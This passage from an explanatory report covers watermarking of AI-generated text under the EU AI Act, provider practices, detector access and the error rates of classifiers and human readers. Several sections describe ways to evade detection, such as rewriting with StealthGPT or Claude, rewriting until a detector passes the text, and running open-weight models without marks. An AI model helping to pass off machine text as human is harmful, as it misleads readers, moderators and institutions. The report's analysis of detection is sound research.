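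The limit applies only to providers, the companies that supply the AI systems. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Freshfields mentions no minimum length for these labels, so an organisation may have to label a short post that its AI provider need not watermark. Someone who posts such text to deceive people has no reason to label it, and if it has no watermark, a moderator has no mark to test for.

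### How the companies apply the rule

Anthropic goes further than the Code requires. It watermarks "all generated text" from supported models worldwide, with no exception for short answers. The mark also appears when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic lists 19 models that support watermarking. Six older ones, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably if someone changes the temperature, top_p or top_k, which control how the model draws its words. An automated posting program that uses one of those models with a changed setting could therefore produce long texts without a reliable mark.

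The draft guidelines generally exclude spellchecking, grammar correction and similar editing from Article 50, but Claude's watermark also applies to text that the model only proofread, as Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. A publisher, by contrast, can print a wholly AI-written article without a label. A person with a proofread email faces less risk than this contrast suggests, because light corrections seldom leave enough of Claude's own words for a detector to find the watermark.

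OpenAI watermarks less text. On October 5, 2026, it announced that it would mark text from ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo reports that the company was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other companies' software, can turn on the watermark for some models in any country, but it is off by default. OpenAI's documents don't explain which ChatGPT and Codex text is eligible, so it is unclear from them whether the company marks answers below 200 tokens.

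Because of this geographical limit, a person in Brazil can write a 500-word article with ChatGPT and publish it for readers in Portugal, and the article will have no watermark. The draft guidelines apply the Act wherever people use the output in the Union, so regulators could question whether marking by the user's location is enough. Garina expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the rules once enforcement begins.

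Google was watermarking text before the rule took effect. ACS reports that Google uses its SynthID watermark for most of the text its AI generates. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also published the code for its text watermark, so developers can add it to models they run themselves with software from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Product | Where the provider marks text |
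|---|---|
| Claude | Worldwide, with possible gaps in six older models when settings change |
| ChatGPT and Codex | In the EU, for eligible users |
| OpenAI's API | In any country, if the customer turns the watermark on |
| Gemini | Google marks most of the text its AI generates |
| Open-weight models | Depends on the company that runs the model |

The rule fits open-weight models poorly because it applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, and not to the models inside them. A developer that only publishes a model may join the Code voluntarily, and the Code encourages it to build in a watermark, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains. The first draft would have placed firm obligations on model developers that signed. Under the final version, a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may rely on that model's watermark but remains responsible for compliance. Someone who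 runs an open-weight model privately can leave the watermark out.

### Access to the detectors

In principle, signatories must offer a free way to detect their marks. Freshfields lists the groups that must have free access without volume limits: regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, civil society organisations and "trusted flaggers", bodies that report illegal content to online platforms. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to people who make unusually heavy use of an expensive detector.

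Ordinary readers have much less access to detection tools for text. PLMJ explains that the Code restricts less reliable tools, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed this approach. OpenAI reviews applications from researchers and expert organisations one by one, and its tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, not the user or the prompt. Anthropic's private preview is open to educational organisations, which are missing from Freshfields' list, and to some businesses that are legally required to check their own Claude output. In contrast, anyone can use OpenAI's verification tool for images and audio.

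Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal led to many current watermarks, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Restricting access to detection tools makes watermarks harder to remove, but a teacher who suspects that a text came from ChatGPT, or a reader who doubts a product review, can check for a watermark only through an approved organisation.

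Even an approved checker has to know which company's detector to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, such as one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, each with its own watermarking key. A person who finds a suspicious post would have to check it with a hundred detectors. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, describes the same problem for fact-checkers, who upload images to each provider's system by hand.

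The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by February 2, 2027. Freshfields sets out four ways to do so:

- a standard public interface that passes each query to the right detector;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use;
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs together;
- another solution that works about as well.

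A single query to all the detectors would save time but combine their errors. If a hundred detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, a human text has a 63% chance of at least one false match. With three detectors, the chance is 3%. To keep the overall rate at 1% with a hundred detectors, each would need a rate of about 0.01%, which would raise its z-score threshold from 2.33 to 3.72. A text would then have to be about two and a half times as long to reach the threshold on average, so short texts would be even harder to identify.

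A signpost avoids this problem because the checker consults only one detector. In free-form text, though, the signpost would have to be a pattern in the words, and it would compete with the watermark for the few places where the wording can vary. A simpler option for Hof's hundred companies is to share a watermark and a detector, which Google notes in its developer guide is possible for models with the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. The companies would have to trust one another with the key, since anyone who has it can imitate the mark. Interoperability alone also doesn't widen access. If only specialists may test free-form text, it will mainly make their work faster.

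### The case for and against the limit

The case for the limit is that detectors would often be wrong about a single short text. OpenAI's detector has an 80% detection rate at 200 tokens. If the signal per token is equally strong in shorter texts, it would catch roughly half of AI-written reviews of 107 tokens and 29% of AI-written posts of 62 tokens, at a 1% false positive rate. If 5% of posts are AI-written, about 60% of the 62-token posts it flagged would be AI-written, compared with 81% at 200 tokens. A platform that tested a million human posts would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce that number to 1,000, but the detector would then catch only about 9% of the 62-token AI posts.

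A provider could make the mark stronger in short text, but that raises the first draft's concern about quality. In the green-list scheme with a quarter of the vocabulary on the list, a detector catches 95% of 200-token texts if about 38% of their tokens are green. For 62-token posts, about 48% must be green. The software would have to push the model towards green words much harder, and a short post has few places where it can do so without choosing a worse word.

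One argument against the limit is that the Code lets providers leave unmarked the short texts people need to flood a site with fake reviews or political comments. One post gives weak evidence, but a moderator rarely has to judge an account by one post. Four marked posts of 62 tokens contain 248 tokens, and by the same estimate, a detector that scored them together would catch nearly nine in ten such groups. Ten posts would contain enough evidence for a detection rate well above 90%, even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A detector can't combine evidence this way if the provider never marked the posts.

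Marking short posts also raises less concern about quality when a provider relies on many posts together, because it can use the same watermark as in its long answers instead of a stronger one in each post. Anthropic's policy of marking all text from supported models shows that a large provider can mark short text too. The 200-token limit is therefore easier to defend as a minimum length for a verdict on one text than as a reason to leave short text unmarked.

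Combining the watermark signal across an account's posts has some difficulties. The detector has to skip the first few tokens of each post, because their numbers depend on earlier words, and it should count a repeated slogan only once. Each provider's signal would be weaker if people wrote half of the posts or if the operator used several companies' models. An operator could also switch to an open-weight model and leave the watermark out, whatever the limit was. Marking short text would therefore work best against people who use the main chatbots and don't try to hide it.

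## Commercial classifiers tested across genres and lengths

A classifier needs only a text's wording, so a moderator can use one when there is no watermark to test for. In independent tests, the best commercial classifiers make very few errors on ordinary prose of a few hundred words and more on shorter texts. The size of the increase depends on the threshold for labeling a text AI-generated, which researchers sometimes choose after seeing the correct labels.

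### How classifiers judge a text

One kind of classifier measures how predictable a text is to an existing language model. Researchers call this zero-shot detection because the classifier needs no training on examples of AI prose. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes ten such detectors. The simplest, log-likelihood, averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token. Log-rank averages each token's position in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely. Language models mostly write tokens from near the top of such lists.

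The difference between human and AI text can be small. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, scored 200-token passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The average log-probability per token was −3.46 for human text and −3.00 for AI text, or typical token probabilities of about 3% and 5%. The variation within each group was almost as large as the gap between the averages. These figures imply that about one in seven human passages is more predictable to GPT-2 than the average AI passage.

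Famous texts can also look machine-written. A model trained on many copies of the Declaration of Independence, for example, can predict nearly every word of it. Unusual subjects have the opposite effect, making even AI prose hard to predict. Binoculars, a widely used zero-shot detector, corrects for the subject by using two language models. It divides the text's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable it is) under one model by the perplexity of the second model's predictions under the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less than either.

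The other kind of classifier learns from examples that its developers have labelled human or AI. *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the leading companies train theirs. Pangram generates an AI "mirror" of each human example, with a similar topic and structure, so that its classifier cannot just associate certain subjects with AI. The company also searches for human texts that the classifier gets wrong and retrains it with them included. Originality.ai trains a relative of the language model BERT on millions of examples. GPTZero became known in 2023 for measuring perplexity, but switched to a trained network that autumn and now sorts texts into human, AI and mixed.

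Both kinds of classifier need a reasonable number of tokens, because a single token provides little evidence of who wrote it. If human and AI texts are equally common, the logarithm of the odds that a text is AI-generated is

Σ ln [ P_AI(token) / P_human(token) ]

where the sum runs over all tokens and each probability takes account of the preceding ones. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a well-trained classifier approximates the total. Suppose that each token multiplies the odds by 1.05 on average. After 20 tokens the odds are less than 3 to 1, and after 200 tokens they are about 17,000 to 1.

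### Four detectors on six genres

The most detailed independent comparison of commercial classifiers is still the one Jabarian and Imas published in August 2025. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and the older open-source RoBERTa, and declared no financial interest in any of them. They collected 1,992 pre-2020 human passages from public datasets: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage at about the same length.

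For each commercial detector, the table gives the share of human passages it wrongly flagged and the share of AI passages it missed, averaged over the four AI models.

| Genre | Average words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0.4% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 2.4% / 3.3% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% / 0.8% | 2.2% / 3.3% | 1.0% / 4.0% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 2.4% |
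| News articles | 460 | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 1.0% / 0.8% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 1.0% |

The commercial detectors made most of their errors on the two kinds of review, which are the shortest texts. They made almost no mistakes on résumés, which are among the most formulaic documents that people write. If mundane wording were the main difficulty, résumés should have been much harder to classify than novels. RoBERTa did badly in every genre, wrongly flagging between 31% and 78% of human passages.

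These figures show each detector at its best. For every detector in every genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that maximized the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate on the same passages they used to measure the errors. Pangram's threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A user who pastes in a text of unknown origin would not know to change the threshold that much.

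With a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. GPTZero's results barely changed from those at its best thresholds. Originality.ai missed 2.7% of the passages by Gemini, 16% of those by GPT-4.1 and 37% of those by Claude Opus 4, although it had missed less than 5% in every genre at its best thresholds.

The average scores indicate which texts caused these misses. On Pangram's scale from 0 to 1, restaurant reviews by Gemini scored on average only 0.80 higher than human ones. Since most of Pangram's scores are close to 0 or 1, it probably rated about one in five of these reviews as human. Its scores for novels did not overlap in this way. Originality.ai did worst on novel excerpts, the longest genre. Excerpts by Claude Opus 4 scored just 0.42 higher than real ones, so the detector probably missed more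 than half of them, compared with about one in ten of the same model's Amazon reviews. A detector can therefore do worst on long fiction if its developers set the threshold badly for that genre.

### Passages under 50 words

Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of fewer than 50 words. The table shows the same two error rates for Pangram and GPTZero, the two commercial detectors that scored every passage.

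| Genre | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.9% / 0.7% | 3.0% / 8.2% |
| Blog posts | 0% / 1.3% | 1.7% / 7.3% |
| Restaurant reviews | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.3% / 12.5% |
| News | 0% / 8% | 0% / 22% |

Pangram's errors remained rare, while GPTZero missed about one short restaurant review in eight. The news figures are very uncertain. The individual rates are all multiples of one ninth, which implies about nine news passages per model, so GPTZero's worst result, a 44% miss rate for Claude Opus 4, amounts to four missed texts. The other genres had only about 30 to 67 passages each, so a 2.5% false positive rate for restaurant reviews amounts to fewer than one wrongly flagged review on average.

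Some of the short AI passages were also unusually easy to recognise. One example in the paper's appendix is a refusal instead of a blog post. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a potentially hurtful joke and offered to help with other wordplay, and this reply was included in the collection as an AI passage even though a spammer would discard it.

The AI passages in both tests were generated with a plain request for clear, human-like writing. When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, while Pangram missed at most 5% in any genre.

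### Policy caps

Schools and platforms often care more about one kind of error than the other. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then compare how many AI texts each detector misses when its threshold stays within that cap.

| Detector | AI passages missed at a 1% cap | At a 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
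| GPTZero | 0.2% to 2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.4% to 14% | 0.8% to 23% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero goes from catching nearly all the AI passages to catching none when its false positive rate is capped at 0.5%. It wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages, about 14 texts, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those texts evidently had the same top score as most of the AI passages, so any threshold strict enough to meet the cap would miss those AI passages too. A school could not reduce false accusations by raising GPTZero's threshold within that range.

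The study also includes a 0.01% cap on false positives, but 1,992 human passages are too few to test it. One wrongly flagged passage gives a rate of 0.05%, which is Pangram's actual rate in that column. To enforce such a cap, an institution would need tens of thousands of human texts similar to the ones it receives.

### Genres at equal length

The genres in Jabarian and Imas's collection differ in length, so the effects of genre and length can't be separated. C-HAT-Bench, a Chinese benchmark, comes closer to separating them because its human texts are all around 1,250 characters long. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 of these texts in each of five genres. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then produced AI versions by continuing the texts, filling in parts of them, rewriting them or generating new ones. The results below are AUROCs averaged over all these versions,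 so they include texts that are only partly AI-written. SpecDetect is a zero-shot detector that measures how the probabilities rise and fall along a text. BLOOMZ-3B and ReMoDetect are trained classifiers.

| Detector | Law | Encyclopedia | Questions and answers | News | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDetect | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
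| Binoculars | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Legal text was the easiest genre to classify overall, and literature and news were generally harder. Watermarks show the opposite pattern and are weakest where wording is most fixed. A classifier needs only a difference between human and model word choices, which can exist even in a formulaic genre. Yang and colleagues suggest that the strict conventions of legal writing make a model's deviations easier to notice, while literary styles vary so much that human and AI texts overlap.

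The ranking of genres varies by detector. Binoculars did slightly better on literature than on law, and BLOOMZ-3B did best on news. Accuracy also depends on the genre of the training data. A Chinese classifier that Yang and colleagues trained only on questions and answers was 61.8% accurate on law, while the same classifier trained on news reached 86% to 89% on the other genres. They tested mostly research detectors, not Pangram or GPTZero, so the figures don't indicate how the commercial tools would do on Chinese legal writing.

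Researchers had found the same problem in English with RAID, a 2024 benchmark covering many models, kinds of text and evasion methods. *Relational Over-Regularization* (Park and Kim, 2026) cites RAID's finding that detection gets substantially worse when a classifier is tested on unfamiliar models, subjects or rewriting.

Park and Kim's own detector had a low error rate in its main test, but the rate rose sharply under some other conditions. The detector represents a document as a network of sentences and measures how similar each pair is compared with the average pair. In their data, most AI models produced bursts of very similar sentences at paragraph boundaries, where they restated the topic. The detector wrongly flagged 1.57% of human texts in the main test and 0.66% in a test on newer models.

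The false positive rate was 25% on human news articles. Reporters return to the main topic at regular points, which resembles the pattern the detector associates with AI. On documents under 500 characters, the rate was 64% to 71% in two of three tests. A five-sentence document has only 10 pairs of sentences to compare, while a 30-sentence document has 435, so a single unusual pair can distort the result for the shorter one.

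### Why short texts need their own threshold

Janga and Zhan explain why a detector can wrongly flag far more human texts when they are short, even if short human texts are no more AI-like on average. Many detectors score a text by averaging a number over its tokens. An average of 50 numbers varies more than an average of 200, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than a thousand to come up 70% heads. More short human texts therefore score above a fixed threshold by chance.

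If the average human score is the same at every length, the false positive rate at n tokens is

1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here n₀ is the text length used to set the threshold, z is the number of standard deviations between the human average and the threshold at that length, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. A 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens corresponds to a z of 2.33. At 50 tokens the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold is 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human texts score above it. At 100 tokens the false positive rate is 5%.

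Janga and Zhan tested this on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, along with AI versions written by two small open-weight models. They set a threshold that gave 5% false positives at 200 tokens, then applied it to shorter texts. The last column shows how many AI texts Binoculars detected when they instead set a separate threshold for each length to give 5% false positives.

| Tokens | False positives predicted by the formula | Binoculars, single threshold | Log-likelihood, single threshold | AI texts caught by Binoculars, separate thresholds |
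|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% |

Binoculars roughly follows the formula because its average human score stays the same at every length. The average log-likelihood score of human text instead falls as passages get shorter, from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, because GPT-2 has less context at the start of a text and predicts it less well. This moves short human passages away from the threshold, so the detector flags fewer of them but also catches very little AI text. Users can't tell which kind of error a fixed threshold will produce on short texts unless they test it on human writing of that length.

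Setting a separate threshold for each length solves the first problem. Janga and Zhan collect human passages of each length and count how many score at least as high as a new text of that length. If 9 of 999 do, the new text gets a value of (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1%, and the detector flags it only if the institution accepts a false positive rate of at least 1%. Over 300 random divisions of the data, this method kept the average false positive rate at about 5% for every detector at every length.

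The log-likelihood threshold didn't keep the false-positive rate at 5% for every genre. At 50 tokens, it wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages, although the average across the mixture was acceptable. A writer whose style is unlike most of the sample, such as someone writing in a second language, could be wrongly flagged much more often than the institution intended.

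No threshold can add evidence that a short text lacks. Janga and Zhan give a formula for the number of tokens a detector needs:

n = (1/ρ) × ((z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores per token of human and AI text, and σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations. The false positive rate determines z₁, the detection rate determines z₂, and ρ is below 1 when neighbouring tokens repeat some evidence. In their worked example, the averages differ by 0.25, both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.54. Catching 80% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate (z₁ = 2.33, z₂ = 0.84) then takes 298 tokens, or about 220 words. As with the green-list watermark, halving the difference between the averages would quadruple the length. For log-likelihood on real text, they estimate that 80% detection at a 5% false positive rate would take about 1,100 tokens.

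One system abstains when a text is too short. It estimates the detection rate at each length and reports "insufficient evidence" if even an optimistic estimate is below a minimum the user chooses. With a minimum of 80%, it abstained with all three detectors at every length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, it gave verdicts only with Binoculars, and only at 200 tokens.

Commercial classifiers use a cruder form of abstention, a minimum word count. Pangram lowered its minimum from 75 words to 50 in version 3.2 because it had become more confident about short posts. Its results at that length are far better than those of the free detectors that Janga and Zhan tested, so a lower minimum is reasonable. But a fixed minimum doesn't account for genre, and Jabarian and Imas's results suggest that 60 words of a restaurant review may provide less evidence than 60 words of a blog.

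### The dispute over Pangram

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for the short story "The Blue Fighter". According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had flagged almost the entire story as AI-generated. Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work". Publishers also use Pangram to check manuscripts, so a flag can end a book deal. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes an author whose agent dropped her after a British publisher's Pangram check, although she had produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Friedman thinks such records prove little, since a writer can use AI at every stage of revision.

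Pangram reports, from its own testing, that its latest version wrongly flags only one text in 24,000. *Pangram 4 review*, by the software company eesel AI, traces the figure to a test on a million English web samples, with a false positive rate of 0.0041%. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* lists the company's own rates by genre, including 0.004% for academic essays and English product reviews and 0.008% for Spanish product reviews. For texts of 50 to 99 words, Pangram's technical report gives a false positive rate of about 0.02%, roughly five times the rate for the web sample, and a miss rate of about 1.5%.

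The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objects to how the company presents its evidence. Some of its case studies report only missed AI texts and others only false positives, and either number is easy to make perfect on its own. Bender is also suspicious of a test in which Pangram flagged none of 25,996 student essays, because perfect results often mean that test data have leaked into the training data. Pangram's own documentation partly supports this concern, since the company warns there that developers can easily train on public benchmarks once they are released. Bender adds that a case study headed "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction" offers no evidence except Pangram's scores, and she places the Caine Prize accusation within a longer history of demands that Black authors prove themselves.

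Old books that nobody has digitised are a good test of a detector because they can't have been in its training data. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026), by a moderator of a romance-book community, used 45 of them. The moderator cut off the spines, scanned the pages and ran 2.9 million words through Pangram in 8,029 segments averaging 359 words. Pangram labelled one segment AI and three AI-assisted. All four contained text that the scanning software, itself an AI system, had invented, such as a table in Chinese on a blank page, so Pangram had flagged no human writing.

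VeryFinePrint, however, misinterprets the company's error rate as the chance that a flagged text is human. If 5% of the segments in a community were AI-written and Pangram caught 98% of them, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would make about one flag in 500 wrong. That is still a very good result, but the share of wrong flags is about 20 times higher than the moderator assumed.

Brinsa reports that a client project ran *Moby-Dick* (1851) through Pangram in blocks, and Pangram classified 44% of the text as AI. Brinsa says the figure depends on how the project divided the novel. The result is hard to reconcile with Jabarian and Imas's, since Pangram flagged none of their 1,000 old novel excerpts at a threshold of 0.5. The difference might come from the novel itself, the division into blocks, or the newer version of Pangram. Anyone can repeat the test, because the book is out of copyright.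 Brinsa also tested a newly written passage corrected only with Grammarly, which scored 100% AI, and then 74% after Claude rewrote it to avoid detection.

How a text is divided can change a detector's verdict. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram called a 5,000-word essay entirely human and a 300-word section of it entirely AI, both with high confidence. It then called smaller pieces of that section human. deBoer says that no AI was involved. One likely cause is that Pangram, at least in version 3.1, scored a document in overlapping windows and then removed outliers, so a lone suspicious section could disappear when the user scanned the whole essay. Whoever wrote the passage, a reader can get opposite high-confidence verdicts by choosing how much of the essay to scan. According to eesel AI, Pangram's documentation states that its confidence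 levels are not calibrated probabilities.

Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, argues that many reported false positives are not real. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, accused one critic of altering a screenshot. Another critic said that Pangram had flagged papers from before AI, but the text was a 200-word abstract, and Whitcomb doubts it is that old. Whitcomb also cites a test of 150 articles that the Pan African Review published before 2024. Pangram, which Spero says was not trained on the journal, flagged none of them. This is evidence against the theory that it mistakes careful African English for AI prose. Pangram also flagged nothing in 80,000 words of Whitcomb's own writing, most of it from two unpublished novels that predate ChatGPT.

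The tests that found no false positives differ greatly in the strength of their evidence. The last column gives the highest false positive rate consistent with each result, calculated with the 3/n rule.

| Test | Who ran it | Human texts | Highest likely rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Pangram | 25,996 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Undigitised books | VeryFinePrint | 8,029 segments | 1 in 2,700 |
| Six genres, 2025 version | Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 1 in 660 |
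| Pan African Review | A writer whom Whitcomb cites | 150 | 1 in 50 |

An outside tester would need about 72,000 human texts without a single false positive to confirm a false-positive rate of one in 24,000. The independent results are consistent with the company's claim but cannot establish it. The upper limit for the books may be too low, because the 8,029 segments came from only 45 books and are not independent samples of human style.

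Accusations that a story was AI-generated are not controlled tests, so they cannot show whether detectors are accurate or inaccurate. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says that detectors flagged a sample she wrote herself, but nobody else can verify who wrote it. Some false positives also never become public. The journalist Alex Kirshner, quoted in The Week, checks his drafts in Pangram and rewrites sentences until it classifies them as human.

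Whether a flag on a prize-winning story can be trusted depends on the false positive rate for contemporary literary fiction, which nobody has measured on a large scale. If 1% of prize entries are AI-written and Pangram catches 98% of them, more than 99% of its flags are right when it wrongly flags one human story in 24,000. That share falls to about 77% if it wrongly flags one in 330, the highest rate consistent with the 1,000 old novel excerpts, and to about half if it wrongly flags one in 100.

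## Human readers, from untrained judges to frequent AI users

Most people do little better than chance at judging whether AI wrote a text, but a few judge full-length articles about as accurately as the best commercial classifier. Both groups notice many of the same features but draw opposite conclusions from some of them. Several of the most useful features only become apparent over a few hundred words, so even a skilled reader has little evidence for judging a two-sentence post.

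### Untrained readers

The most quoted figures date from before 2025 and concern models now several generations old. In 2023 Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-presentations, such as job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles, were AI-generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) gives the participants' accuracy as 50 to 52%. It also cites an accuracy of 46.6% for readers of poetry, who rated the AI poems higher.

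*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists other early results. In 2021, 780 online workers scored 50 to 58% on stories, news articles and recipes by GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2024, 203 people scored 57% on news and 78% on social media comments, both by GPT-3.5. Comments are usually much shorter than news articles, so length alone did not determine how hard a text was to judge. GPT-3.5's comments were probably easier to identify because they did not sound like the comments people write.

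Untrained readers are about as accurate with text from newer models. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages each, from many genres. Each pair contained two continuations of the same text, about 100 words each, one by its human author and one by GPT-4o. Readers who received no feedback picked out the human passage 55.4% of the time. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge single tweets on controversial subjects. The workers were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from a version fine-tuned on 2,000 real tweets.

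Readers with the same skill score higher when choosing the human text from a pair than when judging a single text. Accuracy on pairs equals AUROC, so 55.4% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. If readers' impressions follow a normal distribution, the same skill gives about 54% accuracy on single texts. Moderators and teachers usually face this harder task, because they seldom have a matching human text to compare with the suspicious one.

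Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot distinguish machine writing from human writing. Their 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments of news fragments, and the scores they gave to human and machine writing did not differ significantly. But about 98% of the fragments came from six models, the newest of them GPT-4o, which leaves roughly 46 judgments of human writing. A comparison that small can easily miss a modest difference. The paper also reports that each person judged at least five fragments, but its totals give an average of about two.

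Software can measure differences that untrained readers overlook. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared 120 ChatGPT essays with 240 human essays on the same exam question. The ChatGPT essays had a more varied vocabulary on all six measures, and the newer models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from the human writers. In Dawkins and colleagues' collection of tweets, GPT-4o used far more emojis than people did. The difference implies that counting emojis alone would sort the tweets with at least 86% accuracy. If the tweets in the reading test still had their emojis, the workers made poor use of an obvious clue.

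### Clues that readers interpret backwards

The Czech readers found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one. Always choosing the harder passage as human would have been right about 70% of the time. Readers also expected AI to write in a static, formal and tightly connected style, like that of an administrative document. This helped them when GPT-4o wrote that way and misled them when a person did. Among readers without feedback, those who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time.

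A personal tone can also mislead readers. *LLM or Human?* (2026) credits Jakesch and colleagues with finding that readers treat personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, but calls this rule intuitive but flawed. Chatbots also use "I" and "my" when they write dating profiles.

In one of the 30 studies that Ramos (2026) reviews in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, 20 university instructors were tested on translations from English into Arabic and had a 28% chance of identifying the machine translation. Readers who notice no difference between human and machine text would score about 50%, so a score this far below that indicates that the instructors noticed a difference and misread it.

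Assumptions about quality cause similar errors. In a 2024 study summarised by Milička and colleagues, experienced teachers did slightly better than novices on good student essays but could not classify the weaker ones. The study suggests that the teachers did not expect AI to write badly on purpose.

### What short training achieves

Early attempts to train readers achieved little. In the 2021 study of GPT-3, a short lesson raised accuracy to about 55%, and only lessons with worked examples had a significant effect.

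Milička and colleagues told half of their readers, after each pair of passages, which one was human, without explanation or a list of clues. These readers averaged 65.1% accuracy, against 55.4% for those without feedback, and improved as they went along. In the fitted model, a reader who starts at 55% reaches about 74% by the seventeenth pair. Feedback also corrected readers' confidence, so that those who felt sure were usually right.

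The 65.1% is again a score on pairs and corresponds to about 61% on single texts. Every AI passage came from GPT-4o with the same prompt, so the readers may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's Czech and would have to start again with another model. Practice also has a limit if Loth and colleagues are right that accuracy rises over the first 15 to 20 judgments and falls after about 30, when tired readers increasingly call everything fake.

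### Readers who write with AI

How often the Czech readers used AI did not predict their accuracy. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), experience did seem to matter for editors, copywriters and teachers who use AI for writing, most of whom work as freelancers.

The researchers took 150 English non-fiction articles from eight American publications and had AI models write a matching article for each from its title and subtitle. Average lengths ranged from about 625 to 815 words. They divided the 300 articles into five batches of 60, each using a different source for the AI versions: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, OpenAI's o1-pro, and o1-pro with instructions to avoid typical signs of AI. Readers saw one article at a time without its title, judged whether a human or AI wrote it, rated their confidence, and explained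 their reasons in a paragraph.

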